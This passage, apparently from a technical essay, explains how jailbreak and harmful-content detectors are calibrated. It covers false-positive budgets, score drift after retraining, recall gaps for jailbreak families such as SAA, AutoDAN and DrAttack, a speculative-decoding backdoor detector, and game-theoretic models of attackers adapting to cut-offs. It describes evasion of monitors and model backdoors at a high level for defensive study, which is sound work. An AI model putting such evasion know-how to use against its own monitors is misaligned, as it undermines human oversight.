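Deleting the highest-scoring items without checking them overcorrects, because some are harmless. Removing the harmless ones lowers the cut-off and pushes the false-positive rate above the budget. Bashari and colleagues instead have people label the highest-scoring items, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the harmful ones. In experiments on real data, this improved detection while keeping the false-positive rate within the budget, particularly when the budget was small and the calibration set contained few outliers. For the operator in the example, labelling the 50 highest-scoring items out of 10,000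 would probably find nearly all of the ten harmful ones.

### What a calibration set of 200 can support

For split conformal prediction, Marques gives a minimum calibration set of (1 − α)/α items. The Neyman-Pearson method of Tong and colleagues needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) items. Below these sizes, even the highest calibration score is too low to use as a cut-off. The table compares these minimums with the number of items that Berlin's formula requires for a half-width of 25%. The Neyman-Pearson minimums again use a tolerance of 5%.

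| False-positive budget | Split conformal minimum | Neyman-Pearson minimum | Half-width of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1,280 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 640,000 |

Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated some of their detectors on 200 curated prompts. That is enough prompts for either guarantee at a 5% budget, but the realised rate remains uncertain. Using a one-sided 95% bound, they calculated that chance alone could produce a measured rate of up to about 9%. To be 95% confident of staying within 5%, a developer would have to use the fifth-highest of the 200 scores as the cut-off, which gives an average false-positive rate of only 2.5%.

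Such differences can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. On one family of attacks against Llama 2, the detector MTK caught 11% of the attack prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A developer with 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget could end up at either rate by chance.

With a 1% budget, 200 items are enough for the conformal guarantee but too few for Neyman-Pearson. The conformal cut-off is the second-highest score, and its realised rate has a 9% chance of being more than double the budget. With a 0.1% budget, 200 items are too few for either method. If the developer uses the highest score anyway, the realised rate has an 82% chance of exceeding the budget and averages 0.5%, which in the worked example means about 5,000 harmless items flagged each day instead of 999. Testing the cut-off on 200 more items would be unlikely to show whether it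 meets the budget, because even zero false positives would show only that the rate is probably below 1.5%.

### When a new release changes the scores

Developers retrain classifiers to keep up with new attacks, and retraining usually changes the scores. Suppose a new release of the classifier in the worked example doubles every score. The ranking of items stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but the old cut-off of 3.09 now flags every item that used to score above 1.545. That includes 6% of harmless items, or about 61,000 a day.

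The developer can choose a new cut-off from fresh scores on harmless items, but customers may have built the old one into their own systems. In July 2026, Berlin, of Cisco AI Defense, proposed a fixed scale so that customers would not have to update their cut-offs. For each release, the developer scores a set of harmless items, sorts the results, estimates the false-positive rate at each score, and converts that rate to a position on the fixed scale. A scaled score of 0.5 always stands for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 for 0.01%.

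Between these fixed points, the scale follows the logarithm of the rate, so 0.6 corresponds to about 0.03%. The developer ships the conversion with the classifier in a file under 200 kilobytes. A customer can block at 0.5, raise an alert at 0.3 and send items for further checks at 0.1, and keep all three settings after the next release.

Berlin tested the method on a public data set of 284,807 European credit-card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. He trained a simple classifier on 30% of the data, fitted the scale on 59,706 legitimate transactions, and measured the false-positive rates on another 139,315.

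| Scaled score | Target rate | Held-out rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% |

The errors are small, but the close match at 0.1% is partly luck. Berlin's formula implies that 59,706 items determine a rate of 0.1% only to within about 26%, so another random split could easily give a larger error. The result at 0.01% rests on 13 false positives, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. It is also hard to reconcile with Berlin's reported limitation that 24 legitimate transactions in the calibration set share the highest score. If they do, no cut-off could produce a rate between zero and 0.04% on that set.

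Randomly splitting one data set also makes the calibration and test items exchangeable, but later traffic may not be exchangeable with the calibration items. Berlin notes that changes in legitimate behaviour would shift the false-positive rate at every point on the scale. The experiment used only one classifier, so it shows that the scale can describe a single release accurately, but it does not test the scale's intended use on a retrained successor.

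The scale also doesn't measure recall. Berlin's classifier caught 83% of fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but he points out that a classifier that caught almost nothing would fit the same scale equally well. Tehabsim and colleagues tested how much recall can vary under a fixed budget using MTK, which scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of 1,600 harmless and malicious examples. They redrew the bank repeatedly and reset the cut-off to a 5% false-positive budget each time. On the Mistral model, MTK caught anywhere from none to all of one attack family, on the same test prompts. A developer who ships a new release on a fixed scale therefore has to compare its recall with the old release's separately.

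### A frozen classifier on a changing model

Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. When the developer updates the language model, its embeddings change, so an unchanged classifier receives different inputs. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this by adding artificial drift to the embeddings while keeping the classifier frozen.

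Sahoo and colleagues took 10,000 comments from news sites, half toxic, and obtained embeddings from two Qwen language models, one of them tuned to follow instructions. They trained a simple linear classifier on 7,000 of the comments to separate toxic from harmless ones, and tested it on 2,000 others. They then added random noise to each test embedding, rescaled the result to length 1, and repeated the test with more noise.

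Without noise, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. Noise with a standard deviation below 0.01 in each dimension reduced it by less than 5%. At a standard deviation of 0.028, the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, and more noise made little difference.

The classifier's confidence was only a weak sign that it was failing. Its average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, while its accuracy fell to 52% on a test set where guessing would score 50%. It made 72% of its wrong decisions with a confidence above 0.8. An operator tracking average confidence might have noticed the fall, but could not have told from it that the classifier had stopped working. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that operators need freshly labelled examples at each model update, and they recommend retraining the classifier every time.

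The simulated drift was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They say that noise of 0.02 turns the embedding by about 1°, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of 896 dimensions. The combined noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31°. The experiment therefore does not show that tiny changes break a safety classifier.

The paper also reports a test that added the same vector to every embedding. With a linear classifier, this should add nearly the same amount to every score, which would ruin the cut-off but leave the ranking almost intact. Yet the paper reports that AUROC fell to about chance level under every kind of drift, and it does not explain why a constant shift would do this.

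Real model updates may behave quite differently from random noise. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not know how large the drift in actual updates is. An update changes the model once, so the same text gets the same new embedding each time, and a retrained classifier may learn the new pattern. The real updates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* seem to have shifted the scale of the scores more than they disrupted the ranking, since AUROC hardly changed.

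If a classifier's scores shift but still rank harmful items above harmless ones, an operator can correct for the shift by choosing a new cut-off from harmless data. If the scores no longer rank the items this way, the same procedure will still meet the false-positive budget, but the classifier will catch harmful items no more often than it flags harmless ones. With a budget of 0.1%, it would miss 999 of every 1,000 harmful items.

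## The same cut-off on different harmless traffic

False-positive rates can also change when the classifier and the language model stay the same. A developer may calibrate the cut-off on tidy example prompts and then deploy to people who paste in error logs, write in fragments or argue with the chatbot. If these harmless messages tend to score higher, the same cut-off flags a larger share of them.

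### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect on MTK and three other detectors that read a language model's internal signals. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how training on that prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal, and a linear probe is trained to separate 800 harmless examples from 800 malicious ones. For comparison, the researchers added a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They ran all five on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

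They set each cut-off to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. The realised false-positive rates were:

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
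| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Of the 20 rates, 16 were above about 9%, the most that chance could explain. On WildChat, the other collection of real conversations, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations, although for one it did so by only 0.2 percentage points.

For MTK and the linear probe, part of the gap arises because both also use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Other Dolly prompts therefore get unusually low scores, which pulls the cut-off down. This can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and the perplexity filter drifted too. The small calibration set does not explain the gap, since MTK raised fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat than it did with the Dolly cut-off. Unlabelled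 attacks in the real traffic don't explain it either, since removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak markers changed little.

The gap can be much larger in conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a gradient-based detector whose cut-off flagged 8.74% of synthetic harmless conversations and 90.85% of real ones. An operator who had tested it only on synthetic data could have deployed it without knowing that it would block most legitimate conversations.

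A cut-off can also be too high, as Cunningham and colleagues found in production. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a change in harmless prompts left a cut-off so high that it caught only 3% of the attacks in one jailbreak collection. A cut-off chosen with knowledge of the new data would have caught 25%. A cut-off that is too high is harder to notice than one that is too low, because users complain about wrongful refusals but nobody reports an attack that got through.

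### What recalibration restored and exposed

Tehabsim and colleagues next set the cut-offs on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, depending on the model. Its average recall over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. GradSafe's average recall fell from 75% to 35% on Mistral. Much of the recall under the Dolly cut-offs had come from flagging far more than 5% of all prompts.

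The averages also hide large differences between attack families. The table gives MTK's recall after recalibration for four of them. SAA appends an optimised suffix to a harmful request, Zulu translates the request, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, and DrAttack splits the request into parts.

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
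| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |

Every entry has an AUROC of at least 0.85, and most are above 0.9. SAA on Llama 2, the family mentioned earlier, shows how recall can be low despite such a high AUROC. Its recall jumps from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 false alarms on 500 harmless prompts. The 443 attacks that MTK missed therefore all scored in the same narrow band as 11 harmless prompts. They scored higher than at least 92% of harmless prompts, which is enough for a high AUROC, but just below the cut-off.

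The SAA prompts in the original collection share one underlying request, which might make them score alike, so Tehabsim and colleagues attached the suffixes to 850 different requests. MTK caught only 11% of these prompts on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3, compared with 94% and 97% of the same requests without the suffix. MTK flags prompts whose pattern of similarity to its examples is unusual for harmless text. On three of the four models, the SAA prompts had fewer malicious examples among their closest matches than ordinary harmless prompts did.

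The other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20%. With a 1% budget, no internal detector averaged more than 42% recall.

The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks, then recalibrated. On Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA recall from 44% to 32% and average recall on the other families from 47% to under 10%. The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three models even with a 1% false-positive budget, but it caught less than a fifth of attacks on average. It could usefully supplement an internal detector, as long as the two together stay within that budget.

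These results come from small open models and from attackers who submitted published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector. For some models, the researchers also had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect themselves. Flagging an attack prompt does not necessarily prevent harm. When people checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had called harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The gaps may therefore be a different size in a large commercial system. But they appeared without a clever attacker, and an attacker who can query the detector should find more.

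### Wrong cut-off or wrong ranking

A new cut-off can recover lost recall only if harmful items rank above nearly all harmless ones, so it could not fix MTK's failure on SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, because the ranking is good overall but too many harmless prompts rank above the attacks for any cut-off within the false-positive limit to catch them. The developer would have to accept more false positives or change the scores. On Llama 2, MTK caught none of the SAA prompts at a 1% false-positive limit, and allowing another 2.2 percentage points would be enough.

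In a ranking failure, the detector's scores put prompts in the wrong order. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 on SAA prompts for Llama 3, so a random harmless prompt scored higher than a random attack 91% of the time. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would catch SAA prompts, but it would make the detector worse than guessing, on average, on the other eleven attack families, where its AUROC averaged about 0.64.

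Both kinds of failure can occur together. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, the move to real conversations also reduced AUROC from above 0.97 to about 0.76. A new cut-off could bring the false-positive rate back down, but recall would be lower than in the synthetic test. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* adds that scores can keep the same ranking while a given value, such as 0.8, no longer indicates the same risk. A single error rate at a fixed cut-off isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

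### Prompts far longer than the training data

The Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues built show how a detector's design can determine which error a new population will cause. They chose each probe's cut-off to minimise a weighted average of error rates:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on one data set and wᵢ is its weight. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, here harmless security questions that resemble attacks. According to the paper's outline of its data, the validation set contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight for hard negatives thus had no influence on the cut-off, and neither did multi-turn conversations or long prompts.

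The harmless long prompts were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares five ways of combining token scores into one score for the whole prompt. Only the probe in the last row was trained on long prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
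| Plain average | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, long training | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The five probes perform similarly on short prompts, but on long prompts, averaging the token scores dilutes the harmful request. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 4.5, well above a cut-off of zero. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

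Attention lets the probe give suspicious tokens more weight, but the weights must add up to 1. If each harmful token in the example gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful request makes up 99% of the score in the short prompt and about 1% in the long one. The paper attributes false alarms on long prompts to attention probes in one passage, but its results show missed attacks and no false alarms.

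Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cut-off, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The probe in the table adds up the highest scores from 20 attention heads, which each score the tokens differently. A version with fewer heads flagged only 7.8% of harmless long prompts, though results for such probes varied widely with the random training seed.

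A cut-off that rises with prompt length might work for the probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens, if harmful requests still score above the highest harmless tokens. It would probably not work for the plain average. In the example, the harmful request changes the long prompt's average by about 0.001, and the averages of two harmless codebases could easily differ by more than that.

Kramár and colleagues addressed the problem in two ways. One design averages tokens within windows of ten, using attention weights, and takes the highest window score. This reduces the influence of any single odd token, and the harmful request is no longer averaged with the whole codebase. The other approach was to train the attention probe on long prompts, which cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The window design came close to that result without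 training on long prompts, and the researchers selected it for further experiments.

Even the selected probe's false-positive rate varies with the type of harmless traffic. At the same cut-off, it flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A company that sells to security professionals would have more hard negatives and security conversations in its traffic, and so more false alarms than the 0.7% figure suggests.

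Miss rates on harmful traffic varied even more. For a red-teaming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a narrative, and a judge model checked that the reply to the rewritten prompt was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these narrative attacks, compared with 8.6% of plain short attacks and only 2.4% of short attacks modified with publicly known jailbreaks. A test on known jailbreaks alone would therefore have greatly understated the miss rate on narrative attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21% of the narrative attacks. Another probe missed just 4%, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

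Kramár and colleagues call this adaptive red teaming, but the final version gave the attacking model one attempt and no feedback. In an earlier trial, up to ten rounds of feedback had worked no better than repeating the first attempt independently. That result is weak evidence about skilled human attackers, who may make better use of feedback.

The selected probe's weighted error on the test data was only 2.6%, even though it missed 42% of the narratives. The published weighted errors also match the individual error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. This difference can change how probes rank. The plain-average probe has a published error of 6.2%, against 8.6% for another linear probe that takes the highest value of a moving average. With a weight of 5, their errors would be 12.3% and 8.5%.

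### A baseline that moves with the task

A backdoor detector gives a clearer example of a signal that still works while the right cut-off for it changes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and that a secret trigger activates. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors through speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model has not learned the backdoor, its proposals match the main model's output poorly once the trigger appears, so the share of accepted tokens drops. The detector raises an alarm when this share falls below a cut-off set on clean traffic.

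The acceptance rate for clean queries depends on the task. It averaged about 0.83 on maths problems, where the next token is often predictable, and 0.68 on summaries, where many wordings would work. If clean rates in both tasks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, a cut-off of 0.70 would flag 5% of clean maths queries and about 60% of clean summaries.

Clean and triggered queries remained largely separable. AUROC was 1.000 on maths, 0.979 on chat, 0.965 on code and 0.874 on summaries. When Wen and colleagues pooled all four tasks and scored them without adjustment, AUROC was still 0.969. They conclude that operators should recalibrate on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each task.

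Recalibration could not have helped in another of their tests, where the backdoor only made the model promote a brand in conversations about technology. The replies were so similar to normal ones that AUROC fell to 0.57.

The signal reversed when the draft model carried the same backdoor as the main model. The two models agreed unusually often on triggered queries, and AUROC fell to between 0.08 and 0.13. Flagging high acceptance instead would have given an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.92. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend flagging both unusually high and unusually low agreement when the operator can't trust the draft model.

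### Rankings that outlast their probabilities

Recalibration requires examples from the new traffic, which privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate the probability that a safety classifier had made the right decision. They used 13 public data sets, training on twelve and testing on the one left out, for each set in turn.

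The predicted probabilities were poor estimates of how often decisions were correct. Faulkner and colleagues grouped decisions by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with the share of decisions that were correct. Even for the best combination of estimator and classifier, the average gap was about 21 percentage points. The same combination had an AUROC of 0.78, and the classifier was right about 37 percentage points more often in the top fifth of the ranking than in the bottom fifth. An operator could use this ranking to choose which decisions to check first, but a score of 0.9 does not reliably mean a 10% risk of error. The weakest combination had an AUROC of only 0.55, so not every combination gives a useful ranking.

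Faulkner and colleagues also considered accepting only the highest-ranked decisions and sending the rest to a stronger system. An operator using the best estimator for each classifier could accept between 24% and 36% of decisions while keeping errors among them to 10%. But finding the cut-off requires correct labels. The researchers had these for their test data, but an operator who cannot read the traffic would not, so the ranking can transfer to that traffic while the operator still lacks a usable cut-off.

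### What a developer should report

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend that developers name the population used for calibration, give the realised false-positive rate on traffic like that in deployment, and report recall for each attack family at a stated budget. For MTK on Llama 2, an average AUROC of 0.935 would then give way to something like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Calibration population | About 1,000 real user prompts from ToxicChat |
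| Nominal false-positive rate | 5% |
| Realised rate on 500 other ToxicChat prompts | 5.4% |
| Recall on AutoDAN | 93.6% |
| Recall on DrAttack | 58.4% |
| Recall on SAA | 11.4% |
| Recall on Zulu | 3.4% |

A full report would list all twelve families and the number of prompts in each. One family contained only 19 prompts, and MTK caught 14 of them on Llama 2, a recall of 74% with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 91%. A developer who expects several kinds of harmless traffic should report a false-positive rate for each, as Kramár and colleagues did for long prompts and security questions.

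Detectors that depend on a bank of examples need testing with several random draws of the bank. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK's released evaluation with about 50 random seeds per model. Each seed changed the bank, the sampled attacks and part of the detector. The seeds in MTK's published configuration ranked first by average AUROC on three of the four models and second on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose those seeds, but someone who builds the detector with a different seed should expect a somewhat lower AUROC.

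## Why a fixed cut-off invites adaptation: the theory

The attackers in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues did not adapt their jailbreaks to the detector. The table shows how the worked example changes if attackers do adapt and lower every harmful score by one or two points (a point is one standard deviation) while harmless traffic stays the same.

| Fall in harmful scores | Recall at 3.09 | Cut-off that restores 90% recall | False-positive rate there | Harmless items flagged a day | Precision there |
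|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 1 point | 61% | 2.09 | 1.8% | about 18,300 | 5% |
| 2 points | 24% | 1.09 | 13.8% | about 138,000 | 0.6% |

Offsetting the first point adds about 17,000 false flags a day, and offsetting the second adds about 119,000 more, because the cut-off moves into the range where most harmless scores lie.

A recall target therefore holds only for a stated amount of attacker effort. An operator with a cut-off of 2.09 can promise 90% recall against attackers who lower their scores by one point, but the same cut-off catches only 61% of items from attackers who lower them by two. How far real attackers can lower their scores has to be measured. Theory can help show when the effort is worthwhile for them and how an operator should prepare.

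### A game between a spam filter and a spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats classification as a game between two players. One runs the classifier, gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. The other, the attacker, sends malicious items and can alter them before they reach the classifier, while innocent senders never alter theirs. Each change lowers the attacker's utility, and each malicious item that passes raises it.

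The operator moves first, training a naive Bayes classifier on untampered messages. It adds up the evidence from each feature of a message and flags the message if the total exceeds a cut-off. The attacker, who knows the classifier in full, finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the cut-off, and makes them only if they cost less than a successful message is worth. The operator then works out what each spam message would look like after this treatment and corrects the probabilities:

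P′(x′ | harmful) = Σ P(x | harmful), summed over every x that the attacker would send as x′

If spammers could easily disguise many kinds of spam as a particular message, that message now looks suspicious, even if the original classifier would have passed it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, with a simulated spammer who could add up to 20 words to each spam message. When a false positive counted ten times as much as a miss, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the spammer altered them and all 481 afterward. The corrected classifier missed 93 and produced no false positives, compared with two for naive Bayes.

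The formula reduces false alarms, but it can also miss some spam. If a message looks like obvious spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the formula assigns it zero probability of being spam, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. This lets some legitimate messages through, but it would also let through the same text sent unaltered by a lazy spammer.

A game is in Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium if every change to an input is either impossible or lowers the attacker's utility by one unit. They leave the general case open. When they let the two sides keep responding to each other in the word-adding game, the strategies never settled. Words that made a message look innocent became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The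 spammer then stopped adding them, the filter began treating them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the operator's utility alternated between two values.

### Announcing the rule first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number to choose its pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread books, much as people adjust their behaviour to meet a numerical limit in a law.

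In their game, the operator, called Jury, publishes a classifier. The person being classified, called Contestant, sees it and may change before Jury applies it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Jury's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by what they were like before any change. Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant changes only if doing so costs less than 2.

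In the worked example, an item is accepted if the system does not flag it. Suppose that submitters will lower an item's score by up to two points to get it accepted. With the cut-off at 3.09, only items that originally score above 5.09 remain flagged, and recall is 24%, as it was when all harmful scores fell by two points. An operator who foresees this publishes a cut-off of 1.09 instead. Items that started between 1.09 and 3.09 move down and pass, while those above 3.09 remain flagged because they would have to drop by more than two points. Recall is back at 90%, and the false-positive rate is still 0.1%.

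That false-positive rate depends on harmless users also rewording their items to avoid being flagged. Almost 14% of harmless items initially score between 1.09 and 3.09, and their senders would all have to reword them. If harmless users change nothing, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the system flags 13.8% of their items. A safety classifier is probably closer to this second case, because most people who use a chatbot don't know that their message has a score.

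The main result concerns costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here c₁ depends only on where Contestant starts and c₂ only on where Contestant ends up. Spam can fit this description, because each message has a certain value to the spammer, and the cost of removing a malicious link is the value the message loses. With separable costs, Jury needs only a single cut-off on c₂, shifted to allow for the changes Contestant would find worth making. An efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal cut-off from labelled examples.

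The resulting rule ranks items by how hard they would be to fake, which may differ from how harmful they look. If an attacker can lower a safety classifier's score by changing the wording alone, moving the cut-off won't help for long. The score has to depend on something the attacker can't give up without losing the harmful answer.

Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, which need not be separable, finding even a close approximation to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of finding a local optimum.

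### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop the explicit attacker. They assume only that each model, with parameters θ, produces its own distribution of traffic, D(θ). The loss that matters to the operator is the performative risk, the average loss on the traffic that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

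A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the traffic it produces, so retraining on that traffic gives the same model again. An optimal model may not be stable, because the operator may have to accept a poorer fit to today's traffic to avoid provoking a worse response. The game of Hardt and colleagues is a special case of this framework, and the optimal model is the operator's best move in it.

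In the worked example, suppose attackers lower their scores by one point when the cut-off is 3.09, and by another half point for each point the operator then lowers the cut-off. Each month the operator resets the cut-off to catch 90% of the latest harmful items. The cut-off goes from 3.09 to 2.09, 1.59 and 1.34, and approaches a stable value of 1.09, where resetting no longer changes it. At 1.09, it flags 13.8% of harmless items. Compared with a cut-off of 3.09, it catches 290 more harmful items a day and raises about 137,000 more false alarms. The operator would have done better to leave the cut-off at 3.09 unless a miss is at least 470 times as bad as a false alarm.

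If attackers matched every reduction in full, the cut-off would fall by a point each month and never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how far the traffic moves when the parameters change by one unit, γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β is a maximum for how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is a half, seven rounds remove over 99% of the distance. The monthly reset in the example aims at a recall target and does not minimise a loss, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but it converges for the same reason.

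Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. When traffic responds only weakly, stable and optimal models are close together, at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. Otherwise, a stable model can perform poorly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable solutions can be far from optimal and give conditions under which an operator can efficiently minimise performative risk directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

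### Where safety classifiers depart from the models

Operators rarely know what a change costs an attacker. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each player knows all of the other's costs and gains. They admit that this is unlikely in practice, but think a rough guess is generally possible. The cut-off of 1.09 restores 90% recall if attackers find it worthwhile to lower a score by two points. If that guess is wrong and they find it worthwhile to lower a score by three, recall drops to 61%, and the false-positive rate doesn't show the drop.

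The effort needed to evade a classifier can also fall sharply. The first person to find a working jailbreak may spend weeks on it, while everyone who copies it spends a minute. Hardt and colleagues tested their classifier on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when its assumed cost function was only roughly right. This result suggests that moderate errors in the cost function are tolerable, but it is less reassuring about a drop from weeks to a minute.

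The models also assume that attackers act in their own best interest. But some people who send harmful requests give up after one refusal, and others keep trying long after the answer has stopped being worth the effort. An operator who prepares for perfectly rational attackers will be too strict while few people know how to get around the classifier. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) suggests starting with the rule that suits ordinary behaviour and tightening it gradually as people learn. It mentions writers of self-published romances who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

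Smoothness is probably the least realistic assumption for jailbreaks. A method that appears on a forum can change the harmful traffic overnight, even if the operator has barely changed the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example of an abrupt response. The model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the model alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and its squared error is 1 every time, the largest possible. Always predicting a half would give an error of 0.25.

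Their framework also assumes that the same model produces the same traffic whenever the operator deploys it. But attackers remember what worked, so returning to an old cut-off will not restore their old behavior. Modern classifiers are also usually neural networks, whose loss is not strongly convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the framework so that traffic depends on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more natural, since attackers react to decisions and never see the parameters of a closed system.

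The original convergence theorem therefore gives little assurance that a repeatedly retrained safety classifier will converge. The distinction between stable and optimal models holds without the theorem's assumptions, so a cut-off that has stopped moving may still be a bad one.

### Does it help to hide the cut-off?

In all of these models, the attacker knows the rule, whereas chatbot users usually see only whether the system refused. Hardt and colleagues call keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) argue that secrecy can also make an operator's own decisions worse.

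They consider an operator who chooses a classifier f that allows for gaming and then keeps it secret. Users form an estimate f̂ from the decisions they have seen, and respond to that. The price of opacity is the extra error that results:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where err(f, f̂) is the operator's error rate when users respond to their estimate, and err(f, f) is the rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that openness would have been more accurate.

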